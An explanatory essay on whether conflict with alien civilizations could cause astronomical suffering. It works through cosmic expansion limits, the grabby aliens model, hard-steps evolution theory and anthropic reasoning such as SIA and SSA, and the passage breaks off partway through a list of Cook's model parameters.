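# Conflict with alien civilizations as a source of suffering risk

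## What the question is and what it assumes

Conflict with alien civilizations is one proposed source of suffering risk (s-risk), the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The question is whether settling space would expose Earth's descendants, or anyone else, to suffering caused by conflict with civilizations that arose elsewhere. The discussion is theoretical because nobody has observed such a civilization and no spacecraft from Earth has reached another star. Estimates of which civilizations might meet come from cosmology and models of how life evolves, while expectations about what would happen next come mostly from game theory and the history of human wars.

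Any answer has to compare settling space with staying home, and staying home may not leave this part of the universe empty. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, a brief online essay, draws on two models of spreading civilizations to conclude that humanity should expect to meet others eventually if it expands, and that others will eventually colonize our corner of the universe if it does not. On that view, staying home removes humanity from a possible conflict but leaves its territory to others, and whether this reduces suffering depends on what they do there. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, makes the general point that measures against one risk of this size may increase another.

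### Three sources of suffering

Suffering risks (s-risks) involve suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, according to Baumann (2018) in *A typology of s-risks*. Baumann therefore does not count animal farming as an s-risk, though DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, treats it as the closest precedent, with people killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020. Only a civilization with resources far beyond those of one planet could plausibly cause suffering on the scale the definition requires.

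Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. Some are side effects of pursuing another goal, some are deliberate, and some are natural, such as the suffering of wild animals on many planets. Natural suffering involves no powerful agents, so it matters here only as background. Baumann counts threats as deliberate harm, but they need separate treatment in a discussion of conflict. This leaves three sources of suffering: by-products of other goals, harm inflicted on purpose, and harm inflicted to carry out a threat.

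By-product suffering mostly needs no aliens. A civilization might force vast numbers of digital minds to do its computing, and if those minds can suffer, the harm follows whether or not anyone else exists. DiGiovanni describes one case that does depend on others. A civilization that wanted to avoid harmful encounters might simulate the evolution of other intelligent species in fine detail, in order to predict how they behave, and the simulated organisms might themselves suffer over many generations. This harm could begin long before a meeting, and even if no meeting ever came. (It also assumes that a simulated creature can suffer, which philosophers dispute.)

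Suffering inflicted on purpose comes from agents who want it for its own sake, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. A meeting between civilizations could add to this kind of suffering too. Baumann argues that extreme conflict strengthens these tendencies, but the evidence comes from human history and does not obviously apply to very different minds.

A meeting between civilizations matters most for threats, because a threat needs a second party with something to give up. A civilization that was alone and united would have nobody to threaten, but rival factions within one civilization could threaten each other, so aliens are not the only route to this kind of harm. An agent may threaten harm to win a concession without wanting anyone to suffer. DiGiovanni applies this to AI systems with different goals, which may fail to compromise and then, as a tactic, create outcomes that the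 other side hates, even if none of them values those outcomes. Better values would remove sadism, but they would not be a complete remedy, because two civilizations with ordinary values could still end up in a standoff in which one carries out a threat.

Baumann warns that all such scenarios are informed guesses, and that those on the list might together make up a small fraction of all s-risks, including the ones nobody has thought of.

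### What the physics allows

Nothing travels faster than light, and galaxies typically lie millions of light years apart. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take at least about 100 million years. A commander at a distant frontier could not usefully ask for orders, so the expedition would have to bring any policy it followed with it.

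Cosmic expansion adds a limit on distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates it using the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) keeps a constant density forever. Space between distant galaxies then expands so quickly that a ray of light can cross only a finite part of the universe, however long it travels. Measured in today's distances, light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually cover 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is the radius of the observable universe. Light leaving Earth now could only ever cross the remaining 16.5 billion.

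Ord calls the sphere with that radius the affectable universe. The ratio of the two radii, cubed, gives its share of the observable universe by volume:

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5%.

The affectable universe contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable every year. The radius a civilization can reach is proportional to its travel speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of the speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe.

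The same expansion will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, and Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel from the Local Group to any other. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at around the same time. Until then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages, a war or a dangerous ideology could spread from one to the next, and help could arrive from outside. Isolation will therefore prevent conflict between civilizations from different groups, but only long after most expansion is over, since a civilization moving at a steady speed would reach 90% of the galaxies within its range in the first 60 billion years.

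These limits also determine which civilizations could ever meet. An alien civilization at our own stage of cosmic history can affect Earth only if it lies within 16.5 billion light years. It can reach some place that Earth's descendants could also reach if it lies within twice that distance, since the two sides can travel towards each other. The larger sphere has eight times the volume. A civilization that expands could therefore meet others that could never have reached its home.

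All of this would change if dark energy weakened, and recent evidence hints that it might be weakening. *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (Avila, Mena-Fernández and Vincenzi, 2025) reported a 3.2-sigma departure from constant dark energy, using measurements of the oldest light in the universe and data from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped an eighth of the sky. A later recalibration lowered that to about 2.5 sigma, and physicists conventionally require 5 to claim a discovery. The signal has persisted in 2026. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described further evidence from exploding stars. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the Dark Energy Survey's final results still fit the standard theory imperfectly. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) found no single dataset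 that accounts for the whole effect.

Avila and colleagues note that if the acceleration stopped, travel and signals between galaxy groups would remain possible even in the far future. Taken literally, their best-fitting formula implies that dark energy will stop accelerating the expansion once cosmic distances have grown by about a quarter. They caution against reading it that way, since the formula is a convenient fit to past data and may not hold outside that range. Without a horizon, more civilizations could eventually meet, and isolation would never end their conflicts. The 4.5% figure is the right one to use for now, with the caveat that the acceleration may not last.

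### Kinds of encounter

"Contact with aliens" covers several situations, and they carry very different risks.

Radio contact is the scenario familiar from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. One civilization detects another's signals or engineering from too far away for either to reach the other soon. A message could carry information, or conceivably a threat, but it would not come with military force. Ord points out that even if we saw a civilization spreading through distant galaxies, interaction might be millions or billions of years away, or never possible.

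An old civilization could also find a young one. The gap in power would probably be so large that there would be nothing to negotiate, and the young civilization's fate would depend on what the old one wants. Any suffering would look more like conquest or neglect than like a war between equals. Humanity today could only be on the weak side. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, largely exclude this case by definition. Their "grabby" civilizations visibly change the space they hold and prevent others like them from arising there, so our existence under an apparently untouched sky means that none has arrived. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. Astronomers have found no strong evidence of anyone using energy on the scale of a galaxy, but according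 to the paper, this does not rule out machines that spread quietly.

The most important case for threats is a meeting between two expanding civilizations, which keep settling new star systems and galaxies until something stops them. Each has enormous resources, and neither can assume that it will win. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth's descendants could face such a meeting in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In their simulations, each civilization stops growing where it runs into another. That is a reasonable simplification for working out which civilizations meet and when, but the model therefore has no bearing on whether the border would be peaceful.

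Nor would the parties necessarily see each other coming. Suppose a civilization starts at distance D from an observer and expands at a fraction f of the speed of light. By the time its first light arrives, its frontier has already covered a fraction f of the way. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the warning time is

((1 − f) / f) × (the time light takes to cross D).

A civilization that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light would be visible a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, the warning would shrink to about 110 million years. Ord adds that a patient civilization could stay hidden until the collision by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy it settled, perhaps without giving up much.

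### Who would be meeting

Two expanding civilizations would probably be technologically mature when they met, meaning that they would have found most of the useful technology that physics permits. Hanson and colleagues assume that if humanity ever gives rise to a grabby civilization, it will do so within about ten million years. Even their earliest date for a meeting would leave that civilization some 190 million years of further development. If technology has a ceiling, both sides should be close to it by then, and a head start would give one side more territory but not better weapons. A ceiling is a natural assumption, but nobody has derived it. If it is wrong, a meeting between two expanding civilizations could be as lopsided as an old civilization finding a young one.

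AI systems would probably run both sides, partly because of the journey. A craft has to survive for millions of years between galaxies, slow down at the far end and build an outpost from what it finds there, which Ord thinks would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Communication delays are another reason. An outpost that cannot consult home has to carry its goals with it, and AI systems may be better than human societies at keeping goals fixed. DiGiovanni gives the standard argument that an AI evaluates its plans by its current goals, and so will tend to make sure that its successors share them. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* goes further and treats the parties simply as artificial general intelligences (AGIs).

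Ord, however, takes seriously the possibility that a civilization's values would drift over billions of years until something very different had replaced it. In that case, by the time Earth's civilization met aliens, it might consist of many parties, some as foreign to one another as to the aliens.

### The chain of questions

The risk depends on a series of questions, each of which matters only if the answers before it come out a certain way. Do expanding civilizations meet at all? If they meet, can they fight, or is defence so much cheaper than attack that a frontier simply holds? If they can fight, would they, given that both might do better by striking a deal? And if conflict comes, how much suffering follows, compared with a future in which Earth's descendants had stayed home? In rough form:

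expected suffering from conflict ≈ P(meet) × P(can fight, if they meet) × P(do fight, if they can) × the amount of suffering if they do.

A small value for any term shrinks the product, although the last term could be large enough to offset much of this. The formula also omits extortion. Even if strong defences made conquest impossible, a civilization might still threaten to create suffering inside its own borders, if its neighbour cared about that suffering.

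The terms rest on very different kinds of support. Ord derives the limits on travel from measured constants. Estimates of the chance of a meeting come from models and depend heavily on assumptions about what we can infer from our own existence. Predictions about whether mature civilizations would fight rely mostly on analogy with human states and on game theory, which assumes rational players.

The remaining question is whether early work can change the outcome. One reader of *The (short) case* objected that our current views about aliens matter little in practice, because any superintelligence that descends from us will be far better at working out what aliens are like. That seems right about knowledge but is less convincing about commitments. DiGiovanni's case for early work rests on lock-in, the possibility that the goals of the first very powerful AI systems persist for as long as those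 systems do. A successor that understood aliens perfectly could still follow rules about threats and retaliation that somebody chose carelessly, or that nobody chose at all, before the first launch.

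## How the grabby aliens model estimates when civilizations meet

The best-known estimate of when expanding civilizations would meet comes from the grabby aliens model. Hanson and colleagues fitted it to three facts: the timing of life's history on Earth, when humanity appeared, and the lack of anything in the sky that looks engineered on a large scale. In the model, grabby civilizations start at random places, and the chance that one has started in a given region by a given date grows as a power of that date. They all spread in every direction at the same constant speed and visibly change their territory. Each keeps its territory unless another grabby civilization takes it, and no new one can start inside. Three numbers determine everything else in the model: the power, the overall rate at which civilizations start, and the speed at which they spread.

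Much of this structure comes from earlier work by the physicist S. Jay Olson. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated civilizations as random starting points with spheres growing around them at a common speed. The share of space that nobody has reached by time t is then

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′),

where f(t′) is the rate at which civilizations start per unit of volume at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them has filled by time t. The integral is the average number of civilizations whose spheres would cover a given point, and the exponential turns that average into the chance that none does. Olson took the shape of f from astronomy, by counting Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old that had escaped a nearby gamma-ray burst in the previous 200 million years. Hanson and colleagues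 replaced this count with a power law from a theory of how intelligent life evolves. Much of the dispute about their model concerns that theory.

### The hard-steps rule

The theory began with the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983. Carter noticed that humanity appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years, although nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the lifespan of a star. If intelligent observers usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that they usually take far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce any, and the few that do succeed by luck and fairly late. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) defines a hard step as a necessary step that was unlikely to happen in the time available.

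The rule for how such steps depend on time takes only a few lines. Take one step that happens at random and would need *a* years on average, where *a* is much longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that it happens in time is about T/a. Now add a second step that can begin only after the first. If the first happens at time t, the second has T − t left, so the chance of both is

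∫₀ᵀ (1/a₁) × (T − t)/a₂ dt = T² / (2a₁a₂).

Every further step adds another power of T. For n hard steps, the chance of finishing them all is approximately

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…aₙ).

Harder steps make this number smaller but don't change how it grows with T. At n = 6, doubling the time a planet stays habitable multiplies its chance by 64, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by a million.

The same assumptions also imply that on the rare planets where every hard step happened in time, each step took T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it was. This is because the times at which the steps occur are distributed like n random points on a line, which divide it into n + 1 parts of equal average length. On such a planet, a step that would normally take 100 billion years and one that would normally take a trillion therefore take about equally long on average.

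Hanson and colleagues point out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematical model since 1953, because a cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would normally take longer than a lifetime. Human cancers typically need six or seven. About 40% of people still develop cancer because a body has some 30 trillion cells in which all the necessary mutations can occur. Cancer rates rise with age as a power law, as the model predicts. This supports the formula, but it cannot show that intelligence evolved through steps of this kind.

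### Counting the steps on Earth

Since the average gap is T/(n + 1), any gap in Earth's history gives an estimate of n. Hanson and colleagues use two. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before conditions become too harsh. They put the whole habitable period at 5.4 billion years, so the estimates are

5.4/1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.9 and 5.4/0.4 − 1 ≈ 12.5.

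The early interval could be from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years, so the second estimate ranges from 5.7 to 26. From this, the paper takes 6 as a middle value for the model and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The power in the model may differ from the number of hard steps on Earth. It would be higher if some hard steps happened before Earth formed (if life arrived from elsewhere) or still lie ahead of us, and lower if much of evolutionary history was spent waiting.

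These are loose estimates, each based on a single interval in one planet's history. Earlier proposals varied as much. Carter first suggested one or two hard steps, when people expected Earth to stay habitable for another 5 billion years, and later raised the number as that forecast shortened. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Hanson's 1998 list named nine critical steps from dead matter to visible colonization of space.

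The forecast has since lengthened again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, calculated that complex life on land may last nearly twice as long as previously thought. They considered this weak evidence that there were fewer hard steps and that the origin of life was not one of them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, estimated that plants could last another 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide they can live on. Using those figures instead of 1.1 billion, and lengthening the habitable period to match, lowers the first estimate from 3.9 hard steps to between 2.3 and 3.2. The substitution is not exact, because plants might outlast the oxygen that animals need. If the origin of life was easy, the early interval is not evidence about the number of hard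 steps, and the remaining evidence suggests a number at the bottom of the 3 to 12 range or just below it.

A more basic objection is that there may have been no hard steps at all. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that the spacing looks consistent with hard steps, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years and the longest gaps only two or three times the shortest. But they question the inference that a step was improbable because it happened only once.

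A step might have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants and algae. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to manage a step may have filled the available niche and shut out later attempts. In either case, a step that appears to have happened only once could have been quite likely.

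Mills and colleagues have another explanation for the timing, which is that Earth's atmosphere had too little oxygen for humans until fairly recently. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the past 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Humans could not have appeared much earlier, however easy they were to evolve. This undercuts the calculation from the 1.1 billion years that remain, because on this account the interval reflects the slow chemistry of Earth's surface and is not evidence of how lucky human evolution was.

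They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, then there were hard steps, though geological ones. Telescopes could help settle the matter. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen can have been hard. Until then, n = 6 is better treated as an assumption with some support than as a measurement.

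### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so even the oldest planets around the smallest stars are only a tiny fraction of the way through their lifetimes. If such a planet stayed habitable for a trillion years, a hundred times the Sun's lifetime, then at n = 6 it would have a trillion times the chance of producing a civilization that a planet habitable for 10 billion years has. Nearly all civilizations should therefore arise in the far future, on old planets around small stars, yet we arose almost at the start.

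To put a number on this, Hanson and colleagues calculate how many civilizations should appear at each date t if none of them gets in another's way:

α(t) ∝ ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × ϱ(b) × S(t − b) db.

Here b is the date at which a star forms, ϱ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form at that date, and S(t − b) is the share of their planets that are still habitable at time t. The first factor is the hard-steps rule stated as a rate. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years and small stars are as suitable as large ones, humanity is among the first 1% of arrivals whatever the other settings. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, we are in the first 10.6% at n = 6. With a limit of 15 billion years, we are in the first 10% at n = 3.

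Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's apparently early arrival by proposing that civilizations face a deadline. The calculation that makes us look early assumes that one civilization's arrival doesn't affect the chances of others, which is false if some civilizations expand and take all the available space. Planets around small stars would then never get their trillion years of undisturbed evolution. Only civilizations that arise before the space runs out can see an empty sky, and our date is unremarkable among them. This explanation has the advantage of applying to any kind of life, including creatures from ocean worlds.

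Expanding civilizations could fill the universe even if they were rare, and this conclusion does not depend on hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a model with a constant starting rate and no theory of evolution. With self-spreading machines that could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. A rate ten times higher would fill 99.9% of it. If the machines traveled at close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half. A deadline would therefore be easy to produce, but the model is not evidence that any civilization has produced one.

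The earliness argument is supposed to supply that evidence, but its strength depends on the inputs. Olson's count, which uses no power law and ignores planets older than 6 billion years, puts humanity only slightly ahead of the average date even if nobody ever expands. With those inputs, a deadline isn't needed to explain humanity's date. Humanity seems surprisingly early only if there are several hard steps, or if planets stay habitable for a very long time, or both.

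### Whether red dwarf planets count

The long-lived planets in this argument orbit red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars. If these planets cannot support advanced life, most of the far future no longer counts in the calculation. Astronomers have suggested several reasons why they might not. Flares can strip away an atmosphere, and a planet close enough to a dim star to stay warm tends to keep one side permanently facing it. Hanson and colleagues reply that making small stars less suitable does not remove the puzzle, because the power law outweighs any moderate penalty. Removing it requires ruling out small stars almost entirely, which they think assumes that advanced life can arise only along a path much like Earth's.

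Our own star is evidence here, because it is not a red dwarf. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) simulated a million stars with realistic masses and dates of birth, and compared how well different hypotheses predict that we appeared early and around a Sun-like star. The hypothesis that stars below some mass never produce observers predicted this about 1,600 times better than luck did. A simple universal deadline, of the kind that grabby aliens would impose, did much worse, trailing the small-star hypothesis by roughly 70 to 1 on Kipping's figures. This is because a deadline can explain why we are early but doesn't affect which sort of star we orbit.

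That comparison is somewhat unfair to the deadline explanation. Kipping's simulation has no hard-steps rule and treats every suitable star as equally promising after 3 billion years. Our early date is therefore less surprising there than in Hanson and colleagues' calculation, which leaves less for a deadline to explain. Both explanations could be true, with small stars barren and expanding civilizations filling the universe, but barren small stars would reduce the need for a deadline. In Kipping's preferred version, planets also stop being able to produce observers after 10 billion years. Under that limit, humanity might be no earlier than the first tenth of arrivals, which could be chance.

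Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same two facts. They found that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon but could still extend far into the future, in which case part of the puzzle would remain.

According to *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026), early data from the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that most of the warmer rocky planets around red dwarfs have no substantial atmosphere. The evidence on cooler ones is unsettled. In the nearby TRAPPIST-1 system, for example, the telescope's data count against a clear, Earth-like atmosphere on the third planet, TRAPPIST-1 d, but leave room for a nitrogen atmosphere on the next planet out. Confirming atmospheres on a handful of temperate planets like these would do much to revive the earliness argument.

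### Setting the rate from our own date

The model also requires a rate at which grabby civilizations start, but nobody has seen one start, so Hanson and colleagues use a simulation. They scatter many possible starting points at random through a box of space, with dates drawn from the power law, and then delete every one that an earlier civilization would already have reached. The remaining points form one possible history of the universe. Changing the starting rate stretches or shrinks all the dates in that history by the same factor, so one known date is enough to determine the rest.

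The grabby aliens model uses today's date to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear. If humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within the next ten million years, and nothing marks our place and time as special, then today is roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. Treating humanity as equally likely to hold any rank in the order of arrival fixes the rate to within about a factor of two, provided n, the number of hard evolutionary steps, is at least 3.

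The model uses humanity's date even though humanity has not expanded and perhaps never will. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on an unfamiliar planet and sensing that you could jump 1.3 metres, when on Earth you could manage half a metre. You would learn something about the planet's gravity whether or not you jumped. Olson's version uses a similar idea but compares humanity with other civilizations at our stage, most of which might never expand.

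The model's weak point is its assumption that humanity's place in the order in which civilizations appear is random. This is an anthropic assumption, a rule for what to infer from our own existence. Other rules give other answers, which is why Tristan Cook disagrees with parts of the model. The whole fit also relies on a single date. If humanity is among the first few percent of civilizations, the true rate is lower than the model's estimate and the others are further off in time.

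### Inferring the speed from an empty sky

In the simulations, grabby civilizations already hold between a third and a half of the universe at the average date when a new one starts. If they spread slowly, we should see their territories, most of which would look much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations must expand quickly.

Fast expansion would make the sky look empty because of a selection effect. We can see a civilization only between the arrival of its first light and the arrival of its frontier, which is the warning time worked out earlier. Light from a civilization that started too recently has not reached us yet, and one that started too long ago would have arrived before humanity could evolve. The faster a civilization spreads, the shorter the interval in which we can see it. So when expansion is fast, almost any civilization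 near enough and old enough for us to see would already have taken over our part of space.

The evidence therefore counts heavily against expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light, especially if n is large. Hanson and colleagues estimate that civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. If the speed is within about 25% of the speed of light, a new civilization will more likely than not see no neighbours.

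The model makes the simplifying assumption that all civilizations expand at the same speed, which Hanson and colleagues and Olson both defend. Olson argues that civilizations with billions of years to develop should run into the same practical limits on technology, and Hanson and colleagues add that competition favours the fastest settlers within each civilization. These arguments work best if physics limits speed, and are weaker if some civilizations deliberately hold back, for example to stay under central control. If speeds did vary, the fast civilizations would end up with most of the space, and the empty sky would show only that slow expanders are rare.

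### Whether we would notice

The estimate of speed also assumes that we would recognize an altered region if we saw one. Olson was cautious about this assumption. Solar collectors surrounding stars would turn visible light into infrared, but a civilization with a better source of energy might leave its galaxies looking normal in visible light. In Olson's calculations for 27 scenarios, the nearest visible territory typically covered about 1% of the sky, to within a factor of ten, and lay on the order of a billion light years away. Earlier searches had concentrated on individual nearby galaxies. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, also describes enormous but very distant territories.

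*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a form of expansion that would be hard to see. A civilization sends out probes of about 10 kilograms at 1% of the speed of light. Each needs roughly 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather within hours. The probes repair themselves, build a few successors from local material and otherwise leave their surroundings alone. They could cross the galaxy in about ten million years without producing anything a telescope in another galaxy would detect. Because quiet expansion would take so few resources, the paper argues, any ancient civilization within reach should have left some trace in or near the Solar System, and the absence of any suggests that none arose in our part of the galaxy.

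If we could not see alien territory from a distance but would notice if we were inside it, the empty sky would give us no evidence about how fast aliens expand. Hanson and colleagues accept this, and they suggest searching for faint circular borders where territory ends. Slower expansion would hardly change the dates of meetings, though. In their model, halving the speed also halves the typical distance between civilizations, so frontiers take just as long to touch. The territories would be smaller and more numerous.

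In his essay *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024), Magnus Vinding explores the possibility that civilizations rule large parts of the cosmos without showing it. The grabby aliens model relies on the observation that we are outside anyone's territory. If Vinding's scenario is real, that observation could be wrong, and the meeting might in a sense have happened before humans existed. Hanson and colleagues exclude this by assuming that such civilizations would be visible. That version can at least be tested, since astronomers could in principle confirm it by searching distant galaxies, as Kipping and Lewis note in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024).

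### What the model predicts

From these three numbers, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. We would not see most of this because its light has not reached us yet. If borders stay where frontiers first touch, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Those are average galaxies, most of them small. The Milky Way has as many stars as about a thousand of them, so the lower figure is equivalent to only a hundred Milky Ways. The affectable universe, the region that Earth could ever reach, contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, so it could hold between several hundred and about 200,000 civilizations. This is a rough guide, because the two galaxy counts may not define a galaxy in the same way. An expanding Earth would probably have several neighbours.

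The predicted wait of about 200 million to 2 billion years matches the spread between two of their scenarios, which they report in detail:

| | n = 6, half the speed of light | n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1% have met a neighbour within | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% have met a neighbour within | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% have met a neighbour within | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |
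| Share that can see a neighbour from the start | at least 75% | between 25% and 75% |

Each wait starts when a civilization begins to expand. The bottom row matters because we see no other civilizations. In the slower scenario, which produces the figure of 2 billion years, most civilizations can see another from the beginning, so that scenario fits our empty sky poorly. Hanson and colleagues also note that their power law only approximates the fuller calculation with stars and planets. It fits worst when humanity is among the earliest arrivals, which is also when the waits are longest. The upper end of the range therefore has less support than the lower end, though this doesn't make late meetings unlikely.

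A case with two civilizations shows where such waits come from. Suppose they start at times t₁ and t₂, a distance D apart, and both expand at speed s. Ignoring cosmic expansion, their frontiers meet at

t = ½ (t₁ + t₂ + D/s).

Suppose the two civilizations start a billion light years apart and both expand at half the speed of light, so crossing the gap would take either one two billion years. The neighbour started 500 million years ago and Earth's descendants start today. The formula gives ½ × (−0.5 + 0 + 2) = 0.75, so they meet in 750 million years, after the neighbour has covered 625 million light years and Earth's descendants 375 million. Earth's leading ships first see light from the neighbour's expansion after about 333 million years, which leaves them about 417 million years to prepare.

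In this example, if Earth's descendants don't expand, the neighbouring civilization still reaches them after 1.5 billion years, twice as long as two expanding frontiers would take to meet. It finds them occupying only one planet or star system. Expanding would bring the encounter forward, but Earth's descendants would hold more territory when it happened.

Unequal speeds affect where the civilizations meet more than when they meet. If the neighbour travels at 80% of the speed of light and Earth's side at 20%, the gap still closes at one light year per year, but the neighbour's head start has already carried it 400 million light years. They meet after 600 million years, when Earth's side has advanced only 120 million light years.

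All of these dates for a meeting between frontiers assume that Earth's descendants expand. If one civilization in R becomes grabby, a larger R means more quiet civilizations for each grabby one and a smaller chance that humanity becomes grabby. For n = 6 and expansion near the speed of light, Hanson and colleagues find that R has to exceed ten thousand before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way, and ten million before we should expect one that is active now, if each lasts a million years. Within this model, then, somebody who expects to find ruins elsewhere in our galaxy should put the chance that Earth's descendants ever become grabby at no more than about one in ten thousand.

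## How assumptions about our own existence change the estimate

Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) reports that the grabby aliens model predicts a wait of roughly a billion years before we meet aliens. That figure depends on treating humanity's place in the order of arrival as random. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook tried several other anthropic assumptions. With the same evidence and starting beliefs, the chance that we are not alone in the observable universe was above 99.9% under one assumption and 5% under another.

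### Two rules, one body of evidence

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) limits the pick to observers who do exist, within some chosen group called the reference class. So SIA favours theories on which many observers see what we see, while SSA favours theories on which a large share of the reference class does.

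Suppose a region of space is either sparsely populated or crowded with civilizations, and the two seem equally likely at first. In the sparse version, two civilizations reach our stage, and one of them sees what we see: a universe 13.8 billion years old, a planet like Earth and no sign of neighbours. In the crowded version, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage and 100 of them see this. The other 900 arise at different times, live on planets unlike Earth or can see neighbours.

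SIA compares the numbers, 1 against 100:

P(crowded) = 100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 99%.

SSA, with civilizations at our stage as the group, compares the shares, one half against one tenth:

P(crowded) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

The example changes if we add long-lived planets around red dwarfs. In the sparse region, nobody fills the available space, so another 98 civilizations arise there in the far future, and only one in 100 sees what we see. In the crowded region, expanding civilizations take those planets long before then, so the share with our view stays at one in ten. SSA now gives the crowded region a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. SIA still gives 99%, because the number of civilizations with our view has not changed. This is a simplified version of Hanson and colleagues' earliness argument, which works under SSA only if the long-lived planets are habitable.

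Both rules have awkward consequences. Under SIA, a theory with a trillion times as many observers like us starts with odds of a trillion to one in its favour, before we consider any astronomical evidence. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one. It also leads to the doomsday argument, which *Is Many Likelier than Few* illustrates with urns. If you draw ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten balls or vastly more, it probably holds ten. The same reasoning, applied to your place in the order of human births, implies that humanity will probably end fairly soon. SIA cancels that conclusion, which is part of its appeal, but the paper finds several of the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

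### What Cook's model adds

Hanson and colleagues never have to say how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, because they set the rate from humanity's date. Cook works forward from the planets. The observable universe has roughly 10¹⁹ rocky planets around stars broadly like the Sun and 5 × 10²⁰ around red dwarfs. Cook's model then has eight uncertain quantities:

- the number of hard steps
- their average difficulty, with each step taking anywhere from a billion to 10²⁰ billion years
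- the time that easier steps use up
- the chance of passing any "try-once" steps, which a planet either passes or fails for good
- the longest time that any planet stays habitable
- how hospitable the early universe was
- the share of civilizations that become grabby, which Cook sets at 1% or more
- their speed, with a median of half the speed of light

Because the difficulty is explicit, the model can produce an empty universe. In Hanson and colleagues' version, that possibility never comes up.

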